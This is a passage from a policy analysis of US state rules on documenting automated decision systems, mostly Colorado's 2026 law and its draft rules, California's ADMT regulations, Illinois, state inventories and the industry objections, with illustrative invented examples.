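A deployer must give notice before it uses the system. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough, so a line with a link on an application page would do. The more useful information comes after an adverse outcome, which includes a refusal, a reduction, or terms so much worse than other people's that they limit access. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must provide:

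- a plain description of the decision and the part the system played in it
- a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights

Those rights let her get instructions for seeing and correcting factual errors in her data, and have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the result, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. She can correct a wrong income figure but cannot demand a correction of the score itself, and the deployer or the human reviewer then decides whether to recalculate it.

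Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, though existing discrimination claims remain, with fault divided between developer and deployer. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs four-tenths of one employee. With that staffing, the state is unlikely to check many companies' records unless someone complains, and the people most likely to complain never see the developer's documents.

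### Are the attorney general's rules in place?

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the explanation and on consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The department filed a first draft on August 11, 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), it planned to circulate a revision by September 23. The revision is dated October 6 and was still an interim draft at the public hearing on October 26. No report of a final version had appeared by early December. The enacted text does not make the law's January effective date depend on finished rules, although Davis Polk wrote that it does. If the rules are late, companies will still have to give the notices, with less guidance on what to put in them.

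The statute does not explicitly require deployers to give reasons to a person they refuse. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would add that requirement. The deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" would be enough, but a reference to internal standards would not. If a reason rested on an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it rested on a risk score, the deployer would have to show the person the score. The deployer would also have to state any fact that triggered automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580.

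Under the draft, a deployer that could not explain how the system used a person's data, or why it influenced the result, would be in violation. This clause could improve documentation inside companies even though it doesn't require a document. An employer that had bought an opaque hiring tool, for example, would need an explanation from the vendor before it rejected anyone. Vendors would have to include instructions, as appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an individual result. A vendor that withheld information would have to name its legal authority for doing so, and if the reason was trade secrecy, it would also have to supply a substitute that met the law without revealing the secret. A company that built its product on someone else's ADMT would have to pass the original documentation on to its customers.

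The October draft kept much of this and added a presumption about human decision-makers, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. If an official or manager reviewed the software's output and then made a decision consistent with it, the draft presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The deployer can rebut this with evidence that, for example, the person independently reviewed substantial other information. The presumption addresses the weakness that probably left Illinois's reports on video interviews empty.

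At the hearing, business groups asked for changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups, by contrast, objected that deployers could still use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. The final text may therefore differ from both drafts.

### How much of New Jersey's list survives

| Item | New Jersey A5430 (2019) | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) |
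|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | Introduced version only | Purpose, inputs and outputs | Intended uses |
| Training data | Part of the study | Summary, with checks for bias | Categories, as far as known |
| Accuracy | Part of the study; no set figures | Metrics used and known limits | Known limits |
| Bias | Part of the study; any sign recorded | Risks and steps taken | No assessment |
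| Privacy and security | Part of the study | No separate study | No study |
| How long the company keeps data, and who gets the results | Yes | No | No |
| Outside experts | If reasonably possible | No | No |
| Filing with a regulator | Every assessment | On request; known discrimination within 90 days | No routine filing |
| Documents from developer to deployer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice before the decision | No | Yes | Yes |
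| Explanation after a refusal | No | Yes, with reasons | Yes; draft rules add reasons |
| Correction and human review | Company states whether people can correct or contest results | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits |

A system's purpose, kind of training data and limits must still be documented, as in New Jersey's 2019 bill, but this information now goes to the customer instead of the state. The study of bias and the regulator's file are no longer required. The bottom four rows show duties added since New Jersey's bill, three of which are for the person affected. A person in Colorado will be able to learn much more about her own case than A5430 would have told her, but regulators and others trying to see whether a system treats whole groups unfairly will get less information.

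Suppose the lender from the New Jersey example makes loans in Colorado. Its size doesn't matter, because the law has no revenue threshold. It built its scoring model for its own use and does not supply it to anyone, so the law almost certainly does not count it as a developer, and nobody has to write the five items. The lender must keep enough records to show that it complied, but it does not have to record that the model was built from loans made between 2012 and 2016, or compare refusal rates between ZIP codes. If it found the gap of 30% against 18%, it could leave that out of every document this law requires. Under the 2024 law, the same gap would have belonged in the yearly assessment.

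An applicant who scores 35 and is automatically refused does better. Federal credit law already entitles her to a notice with reasons, and Colorado lets the lender add the state's required information to that notice instead of sending a second one. The August draft includes an example of this kind of loan. The lender would add a link to the model's name, version and developer, the data used and its sources, and an explanation of her rights. She might learn that a particular credit bureau reported the missed payments, check her file there and find that one of them belongs to someone else. She could then have it corrected and ask for a human review. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also treats a final score as personal data that she can request, so she could find out that she got 35.

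The August draft is oddly lenient with lenders about what a notice must contain. The statute accepts the federal notice if it also meets Colorado's own disclosure requirements, which include describing the part the system played. The draft would require lenders to add only the link and the explanation of rights. An applicant would then know that the lender used a scoring model, but perhaps not that the model had rejected the application before any loan officer saw it.

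If a loan officer sees a middling score of 42 and refuses the loan, the October draft would probably presume that the score mattered, unless the lender can show that the officer reviewed the rest of the file independently.

If the lender had bought the score from a vendor, the five items would exist, but the vendor could describe its training data as "loan repayment records and credit files" without giving dates. The August draft calls for enough detail to give the deployer a meaningful understanding of the data, and a careful vendor might include the years. The vendor would have to disclose the score's weakness in a recession only if it knew about it.

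### California's privacy rules

California has imposed similar duties through its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. In 2025, the state's privacy agency finished regulations that include rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and on risk assessments. The ADMT rules apply from January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

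California's rules cover fewer companies than Colorado's, because they apply only to businesses that have roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. They also cover fewer systems, because an ADMT has to "substantially replace" human decision-making. A system doesn't do so if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. California's rules would not cover an employer whose recruiters read every application next to the software's score, but Colorado's could well. California also leaves out insurance and government benefits.

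Where the California rules do apply, they give people more information beforehand. At or before the point of collecting the data, the business must explain:

- which categories of personal information affect the output
- what kind of output the system produces, and how the business uses it
- whether the output is the only factor, and what part a human plays
- how the person can opt out, and how the business would then decide
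- how she can get more information later, and that the business may not retaliate

After a decision, the person affected can ask how the system processed her information, including its parameters and the specific output about her. The business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. One exception covers tools used only to assess a person's ability for hiring or admission, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. A company relying on this exception would be wise to keep test results, so the exception may lead companies to produce some of the evidence that the rules don't directly require.

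The risk assessment is the closest thing in force to New Jersey's impact assessment. A business must write one before it uses ADMT for a significant decision, and before certain other risky uses of personal information, such as selling it. The assessment must cover:

- the specific purpose, with generic phrases such as "to improve our services" ruled out
- the categories of personal information, and the minimum the business needs
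- how it collects the information, from what sources, how long it keeps it, and roughly how many people are involved
- who receives the information, and what the business tells consumers
- the logic of the ADMT, including its assumptions or limitations, and how the business uses the output
- the benefits, the harms to consumers' privacy and the safeguards
- whether the business will go ahead, and who reviewed and approved the assessment

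The fifth item is a description of the system, a requirement that New Jersey's committee deleted from its bill. Discrimination is one of the harms a business may consider, but the rules prescribe no test for it.

A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities that began before 2026 and are continuing, the first assessment is due by December 31, 2027. By April 1, 2028, businesses must send the privacy agency a short filing on the assessments they did in 2026 and 2027, giving the number of assessments and the categories of information they covered. An executive must attest that the business did the work. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must provide within 30 days. This seems a sensible compromise between New Jersey's plan, which required businesses to send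 the state every assessment, and Colorado's, which doesn't require them to send anything.

The lender would again be exempt from most of California's rules. Its receipts are well above the threshold, but California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including loan applications. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers various kinds of data that California's ADMT rules exempt. A lender working in both states would therefore probably design its notices for Colorado. If the lender used software to screen its own job applicants, California's rules would cover those files.

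### Illinois's notice to workers

Illinois added a much shorter duty to its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, signed in August 2024 and in force since January 1, 2026. An employer must notify employees and applicants when it uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. The statute leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. Unlike the 2019 law on video interviews, it does not require the employer to explain how the software works, but it covers far more software and applies even when a human reviewer is involved.

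The same amendment bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. It does not require employers to write an assessment, but an employer that wants to know whether it is complying will need to compare its results by race and sex. Its lawyers will decide whether to keep that comparison. Someone who gets no notice can file a charge with the department, and the claim may eventually reach a court. This gives Illinois workers a more direct remedy than Colorado's applicants will have.

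### Inventories of government systems

States have mostly required government to keep inventories of automated decision systems. Vermont's Act 132 of 2022 requires the state's Agency of Digital Services to inventory every such system that state government is developing, using or buying. The required contents are nearly the same as those in Washington's substitute for HB 1655, which had died three years earlier. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 and California's AB 302, both from 2023, are shorter.

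| Each entry must show | Vermont (2022) | Connecticut (2023) | California AB 302 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All automated decision systems | All systems using AI | High-risk systems, including proposed ones |
| Name and vendor | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| What it does | Capabilities, including foreseeable ones beyond the planned use | General capabilities and uses | Decisions it can make or support |
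| Role in the decision | Final or support | Decides alone, informs or supports | Not a separate item |
| Data | Inputs, how the state gets and processes them, outputs | Not listed | Categories used |
| Bias | Independently tested, known bias or untested | Whether an impact assessment came before use | Measures to reduce the risk, if any |
| Benefits | Yes, with any research | Not listed | Yes, with alternatives and any research |
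| Costs and free products | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The bias row shows how much the wording matters. Vermont makes an agency choose among three answers, including "untested", which is embarrassing enough to prompt a test. California asks for the measures in place "if any", so an agency can describe staff training without revealing that nobody has measured the error rate. Connecticut asks a yes-or-no question about a different document.

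Connecticut's inventory entries contain little detail, but the law's other requirements make up for this. The state must publish the inventory on its open data portal and update it every year. Its policies must require an impact assessment before an agency starts using a system, and since February 2024 its administrative services department has had to keep checking that systems in use do not discriminate unlawfully. California's technology department reports to the legislature each year until 2029, although the department found no high-risk systems in its first inventory.

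HourSet, the invented program that sets hours of home care, would appear differently in the three states' lists. Vermont's entry would include the forty answers, the $90,000 yearly cost and the free first six months. Connecticut's would give the program's name and vendor and state that it supports a caseworker's decision. California's list might omit it, because AB 302 keeps the amended AB 13's limit to "discretionary" decisions, which may exclude a fixed formula. None of the three states clearly requires its list to include the rule that turns answers into hours, which a client would most want to see.

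### New York's LOADinG Act

New York's legislature went further in 2024 with a bill that combined an assessment, a list and a ban. The text of the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, would have prohibited state agencies from using an automated system for benefits, or for anything else that materially affects people's rights or welfare, without continued human review. Reviewers would have had to understand the system's risks and limits and have the power to change its decisions.

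The definition expressly includes software that applies "predefined rules". It excludes spreadsheets and calculators but, on a natural reading, only when they do not materially affect anyone's rights or benefits. This handles the spreadsheet problem better than New York City's task force or Washington's work group did.

An agency had to complete an impact assessment before using a system, before any material change that might alter its results, and at least every two years. The contents were:

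- the system's objectives, and how well it can achieve them
- a summary of the algorithms, and the design and training data
- tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, with remedies for any differences between groups
- cybersecurity, privacy, and public health or safety risks
- foreseeable misuse, and safeguards against it
- what sensitive data the system needs, how the agency uses and stores it, and what control people have over it
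- how the agency notifies people, if it does

The bill applied A5430's assessment to government agencies, with two important additions. It made testing compulsory, and it required an agency that found discriminatory or biased outcomes to stop using the system and any information it had produced. No other law or bill described so far attaches such a strict penalty to a company's or agency's own findings. The penalty might have led agencies to define bias narrowly, because the bill set no threshold and almost any system will show some difference between groups if the tester compares enough of them.

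One of the people responsible for human review had to sign the assessment. The agency then had to send it to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before the system went into use, and publish it on its website. The agency could redact parts of the assessment if it explained how it had decided to redact them. Fraud detection was one of the grounds for redaction, so an agency with a system like MiDAS could have withheld the page describing how the system averaged wages.

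Agencies had a year to send the legislature a simpler disclosure for systems already in use, listing the vendors, the date use began, the purpose, the human judgment the system supported or replaced, and summaries of any past assessments. The other inventories lack the start date, which a lawyer or legislator could use to work out how many years of decisions a newly discovered fault might have affected.

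Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2024 after agreeing with legislators on changes, and an amendment in February 2025 cut it back heavily. Its main remaining documentation duties require agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions and the state's technology office to keep an inventory of AI systems.

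## What were the objections, and how strong are they?

New York's LOADinG Act became law in a reduced form, but most earlier bills on government systems never became law. In January 2022 The Markup tried to find out why. Its reporters counted nearly 40 state bills in four years to study or regulate agencies' use of automated decision systems, read testimony on dozens of them, and interviewed lawmakers and lobbyists. By their count only one had passed, the 2018 law that created Vermont's task force, and Vermont legislator Brian Cina told them the state had ignored the task force's recommendations. The count leaves out Idaho's law on pretrial scores and Washington's on facial recognition, presumably because each covers a single kind of tool.

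The reporters found two main causes. Legislators did not know what software their agencies used, and technology companies and government contractors persuaded them that the bills were too broad, would stifle innovation and would raise the price of public contracts.

The evidence for the first cause is good. New York City surveyed its agencies after the task force reported and listed only 16 systems at nine agencies, which task force members suspected was a severe undercount. In Washington, legislators kept asking the ACLU which systems the state used, but the state's work group rejected the ACLU's proposal to survey agencies.

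The evidence for the second cause comes largely from the sponsors and supporters of failed bills, who have a reason to blame lobbyists. Senator Hasegawa, for instance, called "corporate influence" the big obstacle in Washington State. Yet many of the bills died on introduction, before anyone needed to lobby against them, and nobody testified against HB 1655.

Twenty-six industry groups, representing banks, insurers and medical device makers as well as technology companies, signed a letter against California's AB 13 when the bill only encouraged vendors to write an assessment. Vinhcent Le of the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that helped write the bill, said supporters had dropped private companies from it to reduce resistance, and opponents then argued that it would cost taxpayers millions. Legislators eventually replaced the bill's text with language on an unrelated subject, according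 to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331*.

### Calculators and spreadsheets

Lobbyists repeatedly complained that the definitions were too broad. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made the case more carefully in *Automated Decision-Making Systems*. New Jersey's S1943 covered any "computational process" that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision-making". That would include software that estimates hourly highway traffic so that lanes can close automatically, and the think tank warned that such tools would then need complex impact assessments.

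The warning does not apply to S1943, which prohibited discrimination but required no assessments. A broad definition causes harm only when another clause uses it to impose a duty.

A5430 used much the same wording and did impose a duty. A loan officer who divides an applicant's debts by her income on a calculator is using a computational process to help make a decision. The bill's high-risk tests would probably have excluded the calculator, because one ratio is hardly an extensive evaluation of a person. But they would still have covered some trivial uses. Joshua New pointed out in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* that the 2019 federal bill counted a large system as high-risk merely because it held data on customers' gender identity. A clothing retailer that used such data to divide up its floor space would have had to write an impact assessment. A5430 had a similar test, so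 the objection holds against it too.

AB 13 applied only to software that produces "a score, classification, recommendation, or other simplified output" for decisions that "materially impact a person". This definition excludes the highway and the clothes shop. A total that a clerk works out on a calculator might still count as a simplified output if it determines someone's benefits, and Le said supporters had to add language excluding calculators and spreadsheets.

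Colorado's 2026 law has the most complete list of exclusions. It leaves out calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and tools that only summarize or organize information for a person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law could still cover a spreadsheet that sets someone's benefits without anyone checking the result, because it exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis.

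A few lines of drafting therefore solved most of the problem, so it is a reason to amend a bill rather than reject it. It would also be reasonable to cover some of the systems opponents cited. James McMahan of the Washington sheriffs' association told legislators that SB 5116 would apply to "most if not all" of the state crime lab's work, including DNA and fingerprint analysis. A defendant facing prison because software reported a match has at least as good a claim to an explanation as someone refused a loan.

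Even with the exclusions, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected in September 2026 that the draft rules could cover "a broad range of ordinary business activity". In October, Crenshaw asked Colorado to confirm that the law does not cover "if-then" rules and eligibility thresholds, arguing that people set the criteria and the software has no discretion. That exclusion would be much broader than the one for calculators. People also set the criteria in Michigan's MiDAS, which then applied them to thousands of claimants whose files nobody had read.

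### The price of an assessment

The industry letter against AB 13 predicted that even a voluntary assessment would "discourage participation in the state procurement process". Fewer bidders usually means higher prices, so the argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much an assessment costs.

If each assessment cost $50,000, an invented figure, assessing all 129 applications on Washington's 2023 list once would cost about $6.5 million. On that assumption, AB 13's opponents were right to talk about millions. But Michigan's $20 million settlement would have paid for 400 such assessments, so a state would break even if one assessment in 400 prevented a failure on that scale, before counting the harm to people wrongly accused. Most of the 129 applications probably could not cause such a failure, which is an argument for assessing only the high-risk ones.

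For private companies the cost is roughly fixed, so it hurts small firms most. At $50,000 a year, a lender with 20,000 applicants would spend $2.50 per applicant, and a startup with 500 would spend $100. New Jersey's bill exempted most small firms. Colorado's law has no size threshold and, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, also applies to nonprofits, but it requires much less than a full assessment.

Software also changes constantly. New argued that no company could redo an assessment for every minor update, and the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that some machine learning systems adjust themselves with each new batch of data. The Forum recommended that legislators define which changes count. Colorado's test is whether a change is likely to affect the results in a way that matters for the intended use. That is a reasonable answer, but a developer must still judge when many small adjustments have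 added up to a large one.

By late 2026 the argument about cost had moved to Colorado's draft rules. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of their cost, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final version. Both points are fair, since the rules were still unfinished so close to the law's start date. Three advocacy groups had already answered the general complaint in July, writing in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) that the law exists to protect consumers, not to make these systems easier for businesses to use, and that legislators had already weakened it to reduce the burden. This is a good reply to a demand for further cuts, but it doesn't address how much the rules would cost.

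The October draft would make deployers name their data sources, including particular data brokers, courts, schools and employers, and would presume that they know where their vendors' data comes from. The Chamber wants deployers to name only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". A rejected loan applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment would then have to check one credit bureau after another. EPIC is right that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none. The Chamber's fallback proposal, that a deployer name only the source that supplied it directly, seems workable, since the applicant could then ask that source where it got the record.

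### Whether anyone could test for bias

Pam Kasemeyer, the Maryland Tech Council's lobbyist, told a committee in March 2021 that evaluating software for bias was "an emerging area" and that the state's bill was "jumping ahead of where we are". She feared that companies would stop developing and refining their products rather than risk a reputation for discrimination. Delegate Terri Hill, the sponsor, told The Markup that the bill only asked agencies to identify their biases up front.

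Hill understated what her bill would do. It also prohibited discriminatory systems and, like Idaho's abandoned "free of bias" test, set a standard that hardly any tool could be shown to meet. Kasemeyer's objection is strong against a bill that requires tools to pass an undefined test.

The objection that the field is immature is weak against a duty to report what someone measured. Comparing the refusal rates of two groups takes only arithmetic, and federal guidelines had recommended such comparisons to employers since 1978. A company can publish the rates even if experts disagree about what gap is acceptable. If the field is too immature for a test, the accurate entry is "untested", which Vermont's inventory allows. The fear of looking discriminatory is better founded, since the figures could become evidence in a lawsuit. But that fear is about what the tests might show, so better tests would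 not remove it.

### Human decisions and small firms

New thought the federal bill was wrong in principle because it applied only to automated decisions. He argued that if a decision could seriously harm someone, the same rules should apply whether a person or an algorithm made it, and that stricter rules for algorithms would discourage companies from using software that might do better than people.

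Discrimination statutes cover human decisions too, but the documentation requirements don't. There is some reason for that difference. A biased loan officer affects only her own applicants, whereas a faulty formula affects every applicant it is used on. An examiner can also test software in a way that isn't possible with people, by running the same file twice with one fact changed and seeing whether the answer changes.

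The objection does expose a gap in most of the required documents. Suppose that before the invented lender bought any software, its loan officers refused 40% of applicants from the four mostly Black ZIP codes. The model's 30% refusal rate would then be an improvement, though still a problem when the rate elsewhere is 18%. An assessment that gives only the model's rate could lead the lender to drop the model and return to a worse process. Under AB 13, vendors were to compare a system's benefits with those of the alternatives, and other bills could have included a similar provision for reporting the earlier human refusal rates.

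Colorado's October draft has revived the question of human judgment by presuming that software influenced anyone who saw its output and decided the same way. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The more accurate the software, the more often the presumption will be wrong. He is right about the logic. If an applicant has no income, both the software and any sensible loan officer will refuse her. But only the lender knows what the officer read before deciding, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the lender. Without such a rule, as EPIC warned, a company could avoid the law by having someone rubber-stamp the result.

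New also asked why the federal bill, whose size thresholds New Jersey copied, covered only large companies when a small one can do the same harm to a customer. This objection conflicts with the one about cost, since removing the thresholds would burden the firms least able to pay. Colorado's approach eases the conflict by letting a vendor write the documentation once for all its customers, so a small landlord or clinic needs only to read it and send the notices.

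### Trade secrets

Companies invest in their models and do not want competitors to copy them. The Future of Privacy Forum added that public disclosures can help attackers manipulate a system or identify people in its data. The bills and laws dealt with these concerns in very different ways, listed here roughly from most open to most protective.

| Bill or law | What happens to trade secrets |
|---|---|
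| New York A6042 (2021) | Government publishes source code and training data |
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Public may inspect the builder's files; no trade secret claim can block their use in a lawsuit |
| Washington HB 1655 (2019), as introduced | Vendor must allow outside testing and waive legal claims that would impede it |
| Washington SB 5356 (2023) | Outsiders may test, but the vendor can keep secrets out of the published results |
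| California AB 13 (March 2021) | Agency gets an explanation of how the system works; the public copy can omit secrets |
| New Jersey S4279 (2026) | Regulator can see the assessment, without source code or trade secrets |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Nobody has to disclose secrets, but a developer must tell the deployer that it is withholding something |

New York's bill would have disclosed more than most readers could use, while Colorado's law lets the developer initially decide what is secret. SB 5356 offered the best compromise, because it would have let a qualified tester look for faults while showing competitors only the findings. That approach would have suited WA ONE, Washington's prison risk score.

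Crenshaw also applies the secrecy argument to the final scores that the October draft would let people see, warning that someone could use them to reconstruct the model. This is true of a very simple model. If a formula multiplies five facts by fixed weights and adds a constant, six suitably different applicants could work out the weights and the constant by pooling their files and scores. A complex model would take far more data. American lenders already have to tell refused applicants the credit score they relied on, yet the major scoring formulas have stayed secret.

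Trade secrecy is also a poor reason for keeping an entire assessment private. New, who opposed most of the federal bill, thought companies should publish their assessments with the proprietary parts redacted. He conceded that few consumers would read them, but said organizations such as Consumer Reports could turn them into advice, and companies would then compete to reduce the risks.

### Compelled speech

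The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When a law dictates what a private speaker must say on a subject, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Courts apply an easier test to commercial speech, which comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unduly burdensome. Product labels generally pass. The test may change, because Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Court to reconsider it, according to AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank.

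The outcome of a dispute over a California social media law depended on which legal test the court applied. AB 587 required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and some other categories, with figures on the posts they had flagged. X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued. The trial judge acknowledged that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no economic reason to write them, but applied *Zauderer* and upheld the duty. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed. Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, held that these parts of the law probably compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. According to the opinion, as quoted by Goldman in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s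 Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, a company's view of what counts as racism or misinformation does not become commercial speech just because the company writes it into a policy.

An impact assessment has some of the same weaknesses, since it isn't an advertisement either and a company would rarely choose to write one for the state. But it mostly contains facts about a product, such as the 80,000 loans used to train a model or refusal rates of 30% and 18%, rather than opinions about a public controversy. The risk is greater where a bill requires a company to say whether its system is "fair" or "biased", because people disagree about what those words mean. Bills that require figures instead are therefore safer, and also more useful. Colorado's five items should be safer still, since a seller gives them to its customer to explain how to use the product. Laws that make public agencies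 document their own systems raise little difficulty, because the First Amendment protects private speakers, not government agencies.

The Ninth Circuit left several points open, including whether a state can make platforms disclose their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them. In March 2026 a court declined xAI's request to suspend another California law while the company challenges it. That law requires AI developers to publish a broad summary of what they trained their models on. The judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling concerns the company's evidence so far, but it shows that *X Corp.* has not made every compelled disclosure about software unconstitutional.

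### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the 2024 law. Its six claims rest on free speech, equal protection, due process and interstate commerce, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company mainly objected to the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, which it said would force it to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also challenged an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In its complaint, xAI (2026) quoted Weiser calling the law "really problematic".

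The US government joined the suit on April 24. It argued that monitoring results by group would pressure companies to adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and that such adjustment was itself discrimination. This argument applies more directly to documentation than most of xAI's claims do, because a company has to measure outcomes by group before it can report a gap. But measuring a gap does not require a company to close it by treating applicants differently by race. The invented lender, for example, reduced its gap by removing ZIP code from its system for all applicants.

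No court has ruled on any of this. On April 27, with the state's agreement, a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls this a temporary restraining order, but the judge made no finding that the law was likely to be unconstitutional.

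xAI has yet to make that request. The order gives it 28 days from "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces or amends that law. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new statute and arrived at a deadline of June 11, 2026. The more natural reading is that the 28 days start when the attorney general adopts final rules under whichever law is in force. The docket supports this, since by November 16 it showed no injunction motion, no amended complaint and no sign that anyone thought xAI had missed a deadline.

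The replacement law has removed much of what xAI objected to, including the duty of reasonable care, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that some or all of the claims may now be moot. If the company continues its suit, it will have to challenge the requirements for notices and technical documentation, which look much more like ordinary product disclosures. Read literally, the April order still bars Weiser from even opening an investigation of xAI or anyone else under SB 26-189 when the law takes effect in January, until the court rules or changes the order.

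### Too weak to be worth having?

Advocates often found the same bills inadequate. They mainly objected that a company assesses its own system, decides what to write down and may never have to publish the result. New Jersey's A5430 let businesses choose whether to publish their assessments. Virginia's 2021 privacy law makes companies assess risky profiling, but the assessments stay confidential and go to the state's attorney general only when requested, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

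The criticism of self-assessment is sound. Under A5430's rule on recording bias, a company that never looks for bias has nothing to record. Outside assessors would help, though New York's A6042 would have needed more of them than existed. A cheaper remedy is to give companies less choice about what they report. If a form requires error rates and refusal rates by group, a company can't substitute a statement of good intentions, and a regulator can recalculate a sample of the figures.

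Whether the documentation should be confidential is harder to settle. An engineer may describe a weakness more frankly in a confidential file than on a public website, where a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer will read it. But confidentiality is useful only if the regulator reads the files, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one full-time employee. If nobody in government has time to read them, a published summary with the main figures would probably do more good than a franker confidential file.

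EPIC and its partners found similar loopholes in Colorado's 2026 law. People get the detailed notice only after an adverse outcome, and the groups feared that deployers would decide for themselves what counts as adverse. They wanted the definition to depend on what the affected person perceives. That would be hard to apply, because a lender can't know that a borrower approved at 14% had hoped for 12%. The existing test also isn't much use to the borrower, because it compares her terms with those of similar customers, which she can't see. Letting everyone ask for the explanation, whatever the outcome, would avoid the problem.

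The groups also proposed a much more detailed notice before the decision. It would state the weight the system gives to each kind of personal information, describe the training data and ongoing testing, and summarize any impact assessment required by Colorado's separate privacy law. The weights would answer the question a home care client is most likely to have. Much of the rest would be of little use to a job applicant and would be better placed in a public document linked from the notice.

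The two sides disagree most sharply about enforcement. California's AB 331 of 2023 would have required impact assessments from both developers and deployers and let individuals sue over algorithmic discrimination. It passed two committees before the Assembly Appropriations Committee shelved it. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, told Capitol Weekly that people would make a living from private suits at consumers' expense, but that enforcement by the attorney general would be fine. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said a bill is "just a lot of pretty words" without strong enforcement.

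Huff has a point about lawsuits over paperwork. If anyone could sue because a required section was missing, lawyers could collect from companies whose systems had harmed nobody. But AB 331's suits were for discrimination, which is a real injury. Enforcement by an attorney general is an adequate substitute only if the office has enough staff, and business groups seldom ask legislators to fund that staff. Illinois has taken a middle course for employment, where a worker first files a charge with a state agency and may later go to court.

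## How do the state requirements compare with federal ones?

No federal law requires businesses in general to assess their automated decision systems, but members of Congress have proposed one in each of the last four Congresses. The first version, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, was the model for New Jersey's A5430. Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey introduced it on April 10, 2019, 40 days before A5430, and Representative Yvette Clarke led the effort in the House. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would have written the rules. Wyden (2019) told the Senate that companies would have to assess their algorithms, their training data, and how well they protected personal information, and correct any problems they found.

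### What New Jersey copied

| Provision | Federal bill, April 2019 | New Jersey A5430, as introduced in May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision system | A computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one, and that affects consumers | Same |
| Companies covered | Over $50 million in receipts, or data on over a million people or devices, or a data broker, or controlled by a company that meets either of the first two tests | Same, without the test for controlled companies |
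| Left out | Anyone outside the FTC's jurisdiction, such as banks | Government agencies and their contractors |
| High-risk systems | Five tests | Same five, the first one garbled |
| Contents of the assessment | Description, costs and benefits, risks, safeguards | Same four parts, with one phrase garbled |
| Outside experts | Consult them if reasonably possible | Same, but a state official decides what is possible |
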